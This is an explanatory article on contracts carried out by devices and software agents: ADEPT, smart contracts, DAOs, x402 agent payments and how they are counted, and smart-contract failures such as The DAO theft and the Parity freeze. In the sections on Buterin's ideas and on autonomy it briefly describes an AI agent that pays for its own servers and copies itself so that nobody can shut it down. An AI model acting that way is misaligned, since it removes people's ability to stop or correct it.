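# Contracts carried out by networked devices and software agents without human supervision: how they work, how they fail and how they can be controlled

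## How can a device or program carry out a contract on its own?

A contract is an agreement in which each side promises something, usually goods or a service in exchange for money. To keep those promises, somebody has to notice that a delivery is due, check the price, place the order and pay. Computers have done parts of this work for decades, and in some arrangements they now do all of it. For example, a sensor detects that stock is low, and a program orders more and pays for it before any person has looked. Unsupervised execution means carrying out a contract's steps with no human approval between the trigger and the result.

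Several technologies let a device or program carry out a contract on its own. The Internet of Things consists of physical objects with sensors, computing power and a network connection that can report data or act on commands, such as a door lock that opens from a phone or a warehouse shelf that weighs its contents. An agent is software that chooses and takes actions towards a goal, and an AI agent is one whose choices come from an AI model. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep, designed so that no single party can alter past entries. Each of these can work without the others. For example, a thermostat can be part of the Internet of Things without buying anything, and a lot of software trades without using a blockchain.

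### A washing machine buys detergent

In 2015 IBM and Samsung Electronics presented a washing machine, the Samsung W9000, that could order and pay for its own detergent. They named the project ADEPT, for Autonomous Decentralized Peer-to-Peer Telemetry. It was a proof of concept, a demonstration on working appliances to find out whether the idea was feasible. IBM's *Empowering the edge*, from April 2015, breaks the purchase into seven steps:

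1. The detergent fell below a set level, and software in the washer triggered a reorder.
2. The washer searched the blockchain for an existing contract with a retailer.
3. It sent the retailer a message requesting a refill.
4. It paid over the blockchain, using that contract.
5. The retailer, having checked the contract and received the money, created the refill order.
6. The retailer sent the washer a confirmation with the delivery details.
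7. The washer and the retailer notified the owner.

The owner enters the process at step seven, after the payment, but had chosen the shop, and presumably the product and price, under a contract made with the retailer before the detergent ran low. IBM imagined a later version in which retailers would bid for each order on price, stock or delivery record, and the appliances would choose among them. The demonstration included no bidding, and its washer applied one rule to one agreement.

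IBM used separate systems for messages and money. Telehash, a protocol for encrypted messages between devices with no central server, carried the requests and notices. BitTorrent carried large files such as software updates. Contracts and payments ran on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record transfers. The demonstration is decent evidence that the seven steps can follow one another without a person. But Ethereum was then in alpha, an early test release, so the demonstration does not show how well the arrangement would protect real savings from thieves.

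A blockchain works a little like a public noticeboard where people can add notices but nobody can remove them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI and blockchain technology affect each other, uses much the same comparison. To make a payment, the payer signs a transaction with a secret key. The computers in the network check the signature, agree on the order of transactions, and add them to the record in batches called blocks. Agreeing on the order stops anyone from spending the same coin twice. Each block also contains a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the previous block. Altering an old payment would change the code, so the later blocks would no longer match and the other computers would reject the altered copy.

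The contract in steps two and four was a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. It is not necessarily a contract in law. The program runs only when a transaction calls it. Every computer that validates the chain then runs the same code on the same inputs and must reach the same result. This repetition costs money, so these blockchains charge a fee for each computation, and developers run heavy calculations off the blockchain.

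To pay, the washer needed a wallet, which is the software and secret keys that let a person or program spend assets held on a blockchain. The network checks the signature but not who or what produced it, so a household appliance can pay as easily as its owner. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, describes the key as a bearer asset. Like a banknote, it gives control to whoever has it, whereas the access codes for an ordinary web service have a limited scope and the provider can cancel them.

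Small devices have trouble running this design. A light switch cannot store a long transaction history, so IBM proposed that such devices keep only their addresses and balances and get the rest from a larger device they trust. *IBM's ADEPT Project*, a technologist's commentary, instead favors giving each weak device a software stand-in with the memory and processing power it lacks. With either approach, the least powerful devices rely on another device or program for the contents of the shared record.

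The detergent order lacked two parts that many later systems use. One is an oracle, a service that supplies a smart contract with data from outside the blockchain, such as a price or a temperature. The washer paid in advance, so nothing on the blockchain depended on whether the detergent arrived. If the owner had wanted the contract to hold the money until delivery, it would have needed an oracle, because a smart contract can read only what is already on the blockchain. In a common design, several servers fetch the data independently, and a further step discards the outliers and combines the rest. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can ensure that a rain report came from a particular weather site, but not that it rained.

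The other missing part is a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Ether, Ethereum's own currency, rises and falls against the dollar, so a fixed allowance of ether would buy different amounts of detergent from month to month. Stablecoins avoid this, and new payment protocols for AI agents overwhelmingly rely on them.

### Where the person used to stand

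The seven steps fall into three stages: sensing, deciding and settling. A person used to stand in each of them.

Sensing means finding out that something is due. A person used to do this by opening the cupboard and seeing that the detergent box was nearly empty. The ADEPT washer measured its supply instead, and a sensor is probably better than a person at measuring how much detergent is left. But it measures only what its makers built it to measure, while a person at the cupboard can also notice a second box behind the first or remember that the family leaves for a month on Friday.

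Deciding covers whether to buy, what, from whom and at what price. In ADEPT the owner had made these decisions in advance by setting rules, though the rules could produce something that looked like bargaining. In another part of the demonstration, the washer received a forecast that the price of electricity was about to jump and sent the television a request to power down. The television's software recognised peak viewing time, declined, and offered the washer a payment to delay its cycle by three hours. Both machines were following the owner's instructions, since the owner had already approved payments of this sort and set the rule that the television stays on at peak times.

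An AI agent changes this stage more than the others. Its owner gives it a goal, perhaps with a budget, and a model works out the steps, so nobody has listed in advance everything it may do. Algithami stresses that the outputs of such models vary from run to run, even on identical inputs, because the software samples from a range of possible answers. On a blockchain, by contrast, the same transaction in the same circumstances always gives the same result. When an AI agent controls a wallet, the blockchain permanently records a choice that the agent might have made differently a minute later.

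Settling is the stage at which each side hands over what it owes. A buyer used to produce a card or sign a transfer, and a clerk checked that the money had arrived before sending the goods. Banks can often reverse a disputed card charge, but a blockchain payment normally brings final settlement, meaning that no party can reverse it without the recipient's consent. Algithami contrasts this with a request to a weather service, where a user who gets a wrong forecast loses little and can ask again, whereas a mistaken blockchain transaction may be a permanent loss. A bad reading or decision does its damage at this stage, and this is where a final human check used to be most useful.

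How much of the process runs unsupervised varies, even within a single project. IBM called all four ADEPT trials autonomous, but owners still made some decisions. When the ADEPT washer detected a failing part, it checked its own warranty and, if the warranty was valid, ordered the replacement itself. If the warranty was not valid, somebody had to pay, so IBM brought the owner back in to agree a new contract with the repair firm. This is an early example of escalation, in which an agent passes a decision to a human because the decision meets a set condition. In the fourth trial, shop displays rented out their own advertising space, but the owner reviewed each advertiser's material before leasing the screen.

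AI agents that work with blockchains vary in the same way. Some only read and analyse the record. Others draft transactions for a person to sign, or act within limits that a person has set beforehand. The most autonomous sign with keys under their own control. Only the last two kinds execute transactions without supervision, and the word "agent" alone does not indicate which kind a product is.

### From the vending machine to the self-running organisation

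The computer scientist Nick Szabo introduced the smart contract in the 1990s, before the blockchain existed, as a general way of building agreements into machines. *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1994) defines it as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". Szabo hoped to cut the cost of fraud and enforcement and to reduce the need for trusted intermediaries. One of his examples was a car bought on credit. If the borrower stopped paying, control of the electronic keys would pass automatically to the bank, so nobody would have to be sent to seize the car. Szabo noted that such a rule needs exceptions, since it would be wrong to disable the car while it was travelling at 75 miles an hour on the freeway.

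In *Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1996) called the vending machine the primitive ancestor of such contracts. It takes in coins and, by a simple mechanism, gives out the product and the right change. Buyer and seller never meet, and neither has to trust the other very far, because the machine carries out both halves of the bargain. Its strength helps protect it from theft, but the till should also hold less money than a break-in would cost. Szabo's broader point was that a lock or a coin mechanism makes a breach expensive to commit, whereas courts act after it has happened.

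Szabo's definition now covered "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with the procedures by which the parties keep them. He added that "No use of artificial intelligence is implied". "Smart" meant only that these contracts could do more than paper ones. His definition did not require a blockchain, which did not yet exist. He listed forerunners that were already in use: card terminals in shops, the networks that move money between banks, and electronic data interchange, the standard messages with which large companies send each other orders and invoices.

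The term "smart contract" now has a narrower meaning. According to the glossary entry *Smart contracts* in *Internet Policy Review*, people who work with blockchains adopted it for code that runs on a blockchain. That code takes its inputs from incoming transactions, processes them by fixed rules, and either updates its own memory or produces a new transaction. By Szabo's standard, a bank's standing order resembles this code more closely than a vending machine does.

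Vitalik Buterin, who proposed Ethereum, described a smart contract in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014) as an arrangement in which parties put in digital assets and a formula later divides them, using data that was not available at the start. In his example, a client locks up $500 for a new website. If the client accepts the work, the contract pays the builder. If the two disagree, a judge of their choosing decides after a seven-day wait. The contract transfers the money automatically, but it still needs a human judge for disputes because code cannot tell whether a website is good.

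Buterin placed the autonomous agent at the opposite end. It is a program that depends on no particular human, and nobody even has to know that it exists. A computer virus already fits this description. A more useful example would be a hosting service that sells computing power, rents more servers with the profits and copies itself onto them. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* page traces this idea to a 2011 forum discussion in which the programmer Gregory Maxwell sketched a file-storage program that would earn enough to cover its own costs.

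Organisations come between the two. In what Buterin called a decentralised organisation, people make the decisions under rules set by code on a blockchain. For example, shareholders might elect a board by votes that the blockchain counts and enforces. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which he summarised as "automation at the center, humans at the edges", the program itself makes the decisions in some way and pays people for the tasks it cannot do.

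Whoever controls a program's inputs can control its decisions, so the line between the two kinds of organisation blurs. Buterin proposed distinguishing them by how members regard collusion. Members of a decentralised organisation accept that a majority can act together to steer it, while members of a DAO treat this as a fault. He applied the test to Bitcoin, the first blockchain currency, with an awkward result. In 2013 two versions of the Bitcoin software disagreed about whether a block was valid, and the record split in two. The operators of the main mining pools, the groups of computers that add blocks, met in an online chat and chose which branch to back. Six hours later it had overtaken the other. Most users accepted this as legitimate, so for that episode Bitcoin was an organisation that people ran. The episode also shows that the permanence of a blockchain depends on what its operators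 agree to do.

According to another entry in the same glossary, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, the name now refers to organisations that exist as smart contracts on a blockchain, and no longer to the blockchain network itself. In most of them, token holders vote on what the organisation does. Many would not count as autonomous under Buterin's own test.

### Three things called autonomy

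A lot of confusion about self-executing contracts comes from using one word for three properties. A system may follow fixed rules unattended, as a vending machine does. It may contain an AI model that chooses what to do. Or it may be hard for anyone to shut down because no single person or company runs the computers it depends on.

Allen and colleagues give these properties separate names. They call the unattended running of a process automation. Intelligence autonomy is the capacity of a system to act on its own perception and learning, and execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. The properties combine in different ways:

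| System | Runs without approval of each step | An AI model chooses the action | Hard for anyone to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | Yes | No | No |
| ADEPT washer ordering detergent | Yes | No | No, the owner can unplug it |
| Smart contract on a public blockchain | Yes, once a transaction calls it | No | Usually, unless its authors built in a way to stop it |
| AI agent with a wallet, on a company's servers | Yes, if it may sign payments | Yes | No |
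| AI agent that pays for its own servers and copies itself between them | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it worked as intended |

A wallet gives an AI agent automation, meaning that the agent can trade and pay without waiting for a human to approve each transaction. Allen and colleagues argue in their survey that a wallet adds neither of the two stronger properties, because having money doesn't make a model choose better and its operator can still switch off the server. They drew these distinctions to answer a sales claim by several projects that build wallets for AI agents, which maintain that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn, spend and survive on its own.

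This seems right for the ordinary case, in which a company runs the model on machines it controls. It is less complete for the self-funding programs that people were sketching in 2011, which would pay for the servers that keep them running. Such a program would need something like a wallet to be independent, and a wallet that no bank can close removes one way to stop it. Other ways remain, because the program still depends on someone to rent it a machine. The survey treats agents that nobody can shut down as a serious future danger, and mentions that their access to wallets may add to it.

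Automation matters even without the other two properties. The detergent order used no AI model and could be stopped by unplugging the device, but a faulty reading could still have made it spend the owner's money.

### What a blockchain adds

Most automated contracts don't need a blockchain. The forerunners Szabo described didn't use one, and Allen and colleagues point out that AI agents can use conventional payment systems and already have. The washer could have placed its order through an account with the retailer and a stored card number, and the household would have noticed no difference.

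A blockchain changes whom the parties have to rely on. With a stored card, the retailer records the order and the bank records the payment, and either can correct its records or refuse the customer. On a blockchain, both sides consult the same record, and neither can quietly rewrite it. In the ADEPT repair trial, the service firm could check the washer's warranty in that record instead of relying on what the washer reported. The contract's rules are protected in the same way, since every validating computer runs the code as it stands, even if it is flawed. A program can also create an account without a name or legal identity, and on a well-decentralised chain no operator can block payments from a sender it dislikes.

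Yaga, who co-wrote an overview of blockchains for the US standards agency NIST, says in Machine Design's *NIST Report Explains Blockchain* that users still need trust, though not in a third party such as a bank. They rely on the code, on the computers that run the network and, where data comes from outside, on the oracle. Users of stablecoins must also trust a company. Circle and Tether, which issue two of the main ones, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. A payment in such a token may be final for the buyer and still leave the seller with money that the issuer can freeze.

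The record is also public by default, so competitors can read a firm's purchases unless the firm adds further protection, and every computation incurs a fee. These drawbacks are hard to justify for a household and a shop that already deal with each other through a bank, because they may not have the problem the system protects against.

IBM paid for this work mainly because household devices last a long time and someone has to keep the computers that support them running. The blog post *Device Democracy*, by a contributor to the project, compares a phone that lost its maker's software support after four years with LED bulbs that may last for twenty. If the devices can deal with one another directly, the manufacturer has less to maintain. IBM nevertheless listed scale, security, identity and privacy among the unsolved problems, and expected many commercial systems to combine central servers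 with direct dealings between devices. It recommended starting with cheap devices that stay in service for many years.

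## How much of this is in use today?

The ADEPT washer bought from one retailer, under a contract its owner had made in advance. By late 2026 software can buy from sellers it has never dealt with, and it makes millions of such payments, most for less than ten cents. It is much less clear how many of the buyers are AI agents, or how many of the payments are actually purchases.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research that Visa paid for, separates two kinds of buying by agents. In macro commerce, an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for a person, and the payment looks like ordinary online shopping. In micro commerce, one program pays another, usually well under a dollar, for computing time or for data from an API, an interface that lets programs make requests of each other. Many micro payments run over public blockchains, where anyone can count them,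 but card companies and shops hold the records of macro purchases. The public figures therefore cover small payments far better than large ones.

### How an agent pays through x402

Most of the payments that outsiders can count go through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The name comes from a reply code, 402 or "Payment Required", which the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s and which then lay dormant. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, sets out how a payment works. Suppose an agent needs the current weather at a port:

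1. The agent requests the data from a server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to pay that price in a stablecoin, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain side of the sale, checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
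5. The server sends the data.

The buyer needs no account with the seller and sees no checkout page. A person puts money in the wallet beforehand. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes developers who give an agent an allowance to spend on up-to-date information, help from a more capable AI model, or a security check of code. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value that passed through x402 was in USDC, the dollar stablecoin that Circle issues.

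x402 covers little beyond payment. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) points out that the protocol does not limit how much an agent may spend or confirm that the seller delivered. A seller who takes payment for current weather data and sends last week's keeps the money unless some other arrangement forces a refund. Companies that provide wallets or run agents can add their own limits, and Amazon Web Services has offered budgets for agents' payments since August 2026.

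### Recording what the user allowed

A signature from an agent's wallet proves that the wallet approved a payment, but not that the agent's owner wanted the goods. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this by giving the seller and the payment company evidence of what the user authorised.

The evidence consists of mandates, which are digitally signed statements. In Google's version, announced in September 2025, a user who is present sees the goods and the price and signs a cart mandate for exactly that purchase. A user who expects to be away signs an intent mandate, for example to buy two concert tickets for up to $200 when they go on sale. Only the intent mandate allows the agent to complete a purchase unsupervised, once the conditions are met. A further mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. In a dispute, the parties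 can compare the purchase with the limits the user signed, but a price limit won't settle whether the agent chose suitable seats.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, also announced in 2025, gives a registered agent a token that replaces the card number and works only for that agent, within the permissions the cardholder has granted. The bank can therefore tell an agent's payment from one that the cardholder typed in. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a newer Mastercard tool built on x402, which can carry card payments as well as stablecoins. In Mastercard's demonstration video, the owner of a snack business gives an agent $400 to build and run an advertising campaign. The owner's recorded decision is the total, and the agent buys the images, music, script and advertising space within that limit.

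A video like this shows what a product can do but not how many people use it. Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts that personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots had brought a turning point. But he also said "We're rapidly getting to something that will see real adoption", meaning that real adoption was still to come.

### Counting the payments

In October 2026 Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics firm, published a count of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped to create. Grigera Naón reports that the running total rose from about 1,500 payments in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, gives the end-of-quarter figure as about 138.5 million. Coinbase had designed x402 for commerce between agents, so Chainalysis centred its research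 on that protocol and in effect treated everyone who paid through it as an agent. The data provider Dune does this explicitly in *Agentic payments*, a dataset for analysts, which labels every x402 settlement "agentic", with commerce as its purpose and "high" as the confidence.

But x402 works just as well without an AI agent. Anyone can write a short script that goes through the same steps, and Hodge notes that scheduled jobs, load tests and people paying themselves all leave the same record. Hodge started with the total that known facilitators had settled on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025, which was about $52.7 million across 198.9 million settlements, an average of roughly 26 cents each. Hodge then excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This left $25.62 million, about half the total,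 that looked like commerce.

Hodge applied two tests to find the agents in that remainder. The permissive test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Over some sixteen months, agents accounted for 7.5% of the screened money (about $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (about $150,000) under the strict one.

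Both tests assume that an agent shops around while a script buys the same thing at the same price. Hodge admits that this may miss many real agents, since an agent that does one job may pay the same service repeatedly. The tests can also count scripts as agents, because a simple script that buys data of varying length will pay varying prices. So the true share could lie outside the range. Hodge's figures are good evidence against counting the full $52.7 million as spending by AI agents, but weaker evidence of how much the agents did spend.

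Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, avoided the problem of recognising an agent and asked whether the money ever reached anyone else. They counted 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base between September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million. They then traced where each wallet got its money and where the sellers sent their receipts, and grouped wallets that shared a funder or had suspiciously similar addresses. This let them sort the settlements as follows:

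- In 21% the payment was fictitious. A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed group of wallets and never left.
- In 64% the payer and the seller belonged to the same linked group, although some money did leave the group.
- In 15% the payment reached someone outside any group they could identify.

In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Another operator, lnpay, gave 337 wallets identical sums of $40 or $50. They made 31.6 million payments into lnpay's account, and 98% of that money went back to the original funder. This is cheap because the facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million settlements came to about $355,600, or a quarter of a cent each.

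Payments within a linked group aren't necessarily fake. A company that holds wallets for many customers would fund them all from one place, and transfers between them might record real sales made off the blockchain. Ling and colleagues therefore estimate independent spending as a range. The lower bound is the $187,861 paid to sellers that were listed in Coinbase's public catalogue and outside the payer's group, and the upper bound is the $20.3 million that was not provably fictitious. Blockchain records can't narrow this range, and even independent spending may not have come from AI agents.

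The available counts compare as follows:

| Count | Blockchains | Counted until | Payments | How it treats the payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, as Grigera Naón reports it | Base | Third quarter of 2026 | More than 138 million | Takes use of x402 as the sign of an agent |
| Hodge, for TRM Labs | Base, Solana, Polygon | September 2026 | 198.9 million | Looks for small, varied payments, with a stricter test for lasting activity |
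| Ling and colleagues | Base | 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | Traces whether money leaves a linked group of wallets |
| Visa, with the data firm Artemis | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | Removes payments identified as tests or self-dealing |

The totals agree fairly well, so the dispute is over what they mean. They also cast doubt on steep growth. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million payments on Base in June, and Chainalysis counted 138.5 million by the end of September. If both used the same counting rule, fewer than two million payments took place in between. A running total can never fall, so it stays high even when activity has nearly stopped. Hodge's monthly figures also give reason to doubt steep growth. The number of apparent agents peaked in the middle of 2026 and then fell, and they moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

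Chainalysis has other evidence that use is becoming routine. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within a month. These numbers could reflect developers who rely on agents every day, or operators who fund hundreds of wallets by script and put them to work immediately. Ling and colleagues found several such operators.

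Claims about money also need care. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a count by the firm Keyrock that AI agents had settled over $73 million by April 2026, which is more than Hodge found for all x402 users over a longer period. Visa puts the average payment at a fraction of a cent, but its own totals of $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments give an average of about 14 cents.

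The distinction between AI agents and scripts matters less for unsupervised execution than for marketing. A script that buys data every hour without human approval makes unsupervised purchases, as the washer did. The x402 figures show that software can do this cheaply and at very large scale. They are poor evidence that AI agents are making economic choices, because most of the recorded payments moved between wallets that seem to be linked.

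### Shopping on a person's behalf

Agents that buy for consumers leave less evidence. *Flagship Market Tracker* (Brown and Stamenic, 2026) reports that visits to retail and travel sites from AI tools grew more than tenfold in fifteen months but still made up less than 1% of all visits to those sites in January. Usually a chatbot has only sent the shopper to the site, where a person may still choose and pay.

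Forecasts are far larger. Morgan Stanley estimates that agents could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, and McKinsey estimates $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. PayPal's *What merchants really think about agentic commerce* gives $1.7 trillion for the same year. PayPal sells payment services to the merchants it is addressing, and banks and consultancies earn fees from companies that prepare for such a market. The spread also suggests that the forecasters are counting different things. If an assistant recommends shoes and a person presses "buy", a forecast may count the purchase as agentic, even though a person approved the contract. Activant Capital doubts that the totals are useful, and notes that after 25 years online shops take only about one in six US retail dollars.

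### Ordering and negotiating in supply chains

Companies have let computers place routine orders for far longer than x402 has existed. A stock program subtracts each sale from the quantity on the shelf and orders more when the stock falls to a set level, the reorder point. This level is usually the expected sales during the delivery time plus a safety stock. If a shop sells 20 boxes a day, delivery takes five days and the manager wants 30 boxes in reserve, the program orders more when 20 × 5 + 30 = 130 boxes are left. It sends the order to the supplier as a standard electronic message, at prices that people agreed earlier. People still choose the supplier, negotiate the contract and deal with unusual weeks, such as those with a promotion that the sales history doesn't predict. These orders are recorded in private company systems, so there is no public total to compare with the x402 counts.

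Since 2016, Amazon's Dash Replenishment service has also let connected printers and washing machines in homes reorder supplies through the owner's Amazon account. The service works much like the ADEPT washer IBM demonstrated, but uses a stored card instead of a blockchain.

Automated negotiation is more recent. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and can't bargain with each of them, so it tried a chatbot made by Pactum on some of the smaller ones. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in Canada with 89 suppliers of goods that Walmart uses but does not resell, such as shopping carts. The chatbot offered each supplier trade-offs between price, payment time and other terms. It reached agreement with 64% of them, after eleven days on average, and saved 1.5% of the spending involved. When Walmart extended the system to other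 countries, it reached agreement with 68% of suppliers and saved 3% on average.

People still made several of the decisions. Walmart's buyers chose suppliers the company had already approved and decided in advance which trade-offs were acceptable. The chatbot negotiated with a person, who could make a counteroffer or walk away. DeWitt worked for Walmart, so the figures come from a customer that had chosen to expand the project. Walmart had often not negotiated these contracts at all before, so the savings don't show that the chatbot bargains better than an experienced buyer.

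Researchers have tried to join such pieces into a whole chain. *Towards Autonomous Supply Chains* (Xu, Mak and colleagues, 2024) defines a supply chain that could run itself and illustrates it with a meat supply chain in which software agents handle the dealings between stages. It also proposes a seven-level scale of autonomy, similar to those for self-driving cars. The system is an early demonstration, and its designers chose which parties take part and what each agent aims for. In a working business, people would have to keep making those decisions as suppliers fail and new ones appear.

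TradeLens, a shipping blockchain from IBM and the container line Maersk, got much further into real use before it closed. From 2018 it gave shippers, ports, carriers and customs offices a shared record of where containers were and which documents had arrived. Several of Maersk's largest rivals joined. TradeLens mostly shared information; people and existing systems still booked the cargo, cleared it through customs and paid for it. In November 2022 the two companies announced its closure. Maersk said the platform worked but had not achieved the full industry cooperation it needed to be financially viable. A shared record is of little use to a port if half its ships aren't in it, and better code would not have removed rival carriers' obvious reason to be wary of a system that Maersk had helped to build.

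### What holds adoption back

Cost was the original obstacle to very small payments. OpenZeppelin puts the minimum fee on a card payment at about 30 cents, three times the price of a ten-cent piece of data. Network fees on Base are about a quarter of a cent, which removes most of this obstacle. Facilitators currently pay these fees, but a buyer or seller will have to pay them if the facilitators stop.

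Making a separate blockchain payment for each request adds delay, which matters when an agent makes hundreds of requests in a row. According to Galaxy, a digital-asset company, version 2 of x402 lets a buyer pay once and reuse its access for later requests. This also makes subscriptions and prepaid accounts possible, which are the kind of ordinary business arrangements x402 was supposed to replace.

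Agents also have little to buy. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but only 811 recipients behind them, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. When the team sent a request to each of the 910 websites behind the offers, only 474 replied with a working demand for payment. Hodge argues that a seller who wants agents as customers needs a price for each request and a page that software can find and read by itself.

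Large shops may not want software agents as customers. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop for its user, and accused it of passing off the agent's visits as a person's. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep showing shoppers advertisements. Both claims can be true, because a shop has a security reason to know when software is using a customer's account and also loses income if the customer never sees the page.

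Banks have reasons to block agents as well. Their checks often depend on a person who can confirm a payment or wait while someone reviews it, and Hodge notes that an x402 payment has no such step. The payments are also too small to trigger limits on value but frequent enough to exceed limits on number, so a bank must either change its rules or block many legitimate payments. Visa adds that the procedures for disputed card payments are designed for a single clear order, and that nobody has settled how to reverse a bad payment after money has passed through a chain of agents. Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues write in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that financial and consumer law also developed around purchases that a human decided to make.

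## What goes wrong when a contract runs exactly as written?

A smart contract runs its code on the data it receives, and either the code or the data can differ from what the parties meant. If the same refund request arrives five times in a minute, a clerk will probably stop and ask why, but a smart contract will pay every time if its code allows it. The best-documented losses come from finance on blockchains, where the code, the payments and the mistakes are all public, but a contract that pays for detergent or fish has the same weaknesses.

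### The fund that paid before it updated its records

The DAO was an investment fund launched on Ethereum in spring 2016. People bought its tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance. A member who disagreed with the majority could leave by splitting off a "child DAO", a new fund with the same code, and moving their share into it. On 17 June somebody used this exit to take far more ether than their share.

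Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the flaw to a cash machine that checks a balance, hands out the money and only then deducts it. At a real cash machine this order would rarely matter, because a customer can't start a second withdrawal in the middle of the first. On a blockchain the customer can be a program, which can do exactly that. Suppose a program has 100 ether in a fund with this flaw:

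1. The program asks to withdraw its 100 ether.
2. The fund checks its records, which show 100 ether, and sends the money.
3. The arrival of the money triggers the program, which immediately asks for 100 ether again.
4. The fund has not yet reached the line of code that reduces the balance. Its records still show 100 ether, so it pays again.

Programmers call this flaw reentrancy because the attacker re-enters a function before it has finished. The usual fix is to have the fund reduce the balance before it pays, rather than after. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, a notice from the day of the theft, Buterin (2016) explained that the attacker was calling the split function from inside itself to collect the same ether many times in a single transaction.

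WithSecure Labs (2016) put the loss at 3.6 million ether (about $53 million at the time), a third of the fund's money. Fortune put it at roughly $60 million. The flaw was already well known. Hacking Distributed, a blog that had called for a moratorium on the fund, pointed out in *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) that an earlier audit of Ethereum had identified the problem. According to WithSecure Labs, the developers knew of it by 12 June, when one of the fund's creators wrote that a similar bug in another project did not put The DAO at risk.

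Ethereum worked properly throughout and ran the fund's code exactly as written. Some people argued that the attacker had used a feature and stolen nothing, because The DAO's terms put the code above any description of it in English. But the people who bought tokens surely did not mean to offer the fund's money to anyone who could take it by calling a function repeatedly.

The child DAO's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing anything for about 27 days, which left time to respond. Buterin's notice proposed a software change that would have frozen the ether without reversing any transaction. On 20 July most of the network's operators went further and adopted software that moved the ether to a contract from which token holders could reclaim it. This was a hard fork, a change of rules that the old software rejects, so anyone who refuses the change stays on a separate chain.

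Some refused to accept the fork. Fortune (2016) reported complaints that influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO and stood to gain from it. The fork reversed the theft, but the theft still stands on the old chain, which carried on under the name Ethereum Classic. The attacker's holdings there remained largely intact and were worth around $7 million that September.

### The library that anyone could delete

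In November 2017 a different mistake locked up a larger sum, and no fork recovered it. Parity Technologies offered free software for multi-signature wallets, which release money only when several people have signed. *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* (2017), an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, explains that each customer had their own small contract, and that all of these relied on one shared contract, the library, for basic functions such as sending money. Parity had put the library on the blockchain on 20 July to fix an earlier flaw, which thieves had used the day before to steal more than $30 million.

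Parity had been advised in August to initialise the library, the step that gives such a contract an owner, but it never did. On 6 November a user called devops199 initialised it, became its owner, and then called a function that deleted it. The wallets that depended on the library could no longer send money. The user gained nothing and wrote "I accidentally killed it", according to Finance Magnates' *Parity: ETH Freeze "Could Have Been Avoided"*. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* reported that Parity later counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774 ether, then worth $162 million.

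The small contracts had no way to switch to another library, so only a change to Ethereum itself could release the money. Parity proposed letting developers put new code at the address of a deleted contract. Hacking Distributed's *Ether Resurrection* (2017) warned that this would create a general security problem. People had entrusted money to contracts whose code they could read and believed nobody could alter. Under Parity's proposal, the developer of any contract with a delete function could delete it and put different code in its place. Ethereum's users never agreed on a rescue, and the ether stayed frozen.

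The DAO theft was reversed and the Parity freeze was not, probably partly because the theft involved more ether. The DAO's attacker held about 4% of all ether, enough to worry people who had never invested in the fund. The Parity freeze affected about half a percent, and no thief gained any ether from it.

### What is usually wrong with the code

Developers now know to look for reentrancy, and it accounts for a small share of recent thefts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, collected 541 thefts from smart contracts between 2020 and 2026 and classified them by what was wrong in the code:

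| Flaw | Share of thefts | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | 32% | The contract calculates balances, shares or rewards wrongly |
| Price manipulation | 23% | The contract relies on a price that an attacker can move |
| Access control | 18% | Outsiders can use a function meant for the owner |
| Input validation | 17% | The contract accepts a request that it should have checked |
| Reentrancy | 9% | An attacker can call a function again before it has finished |

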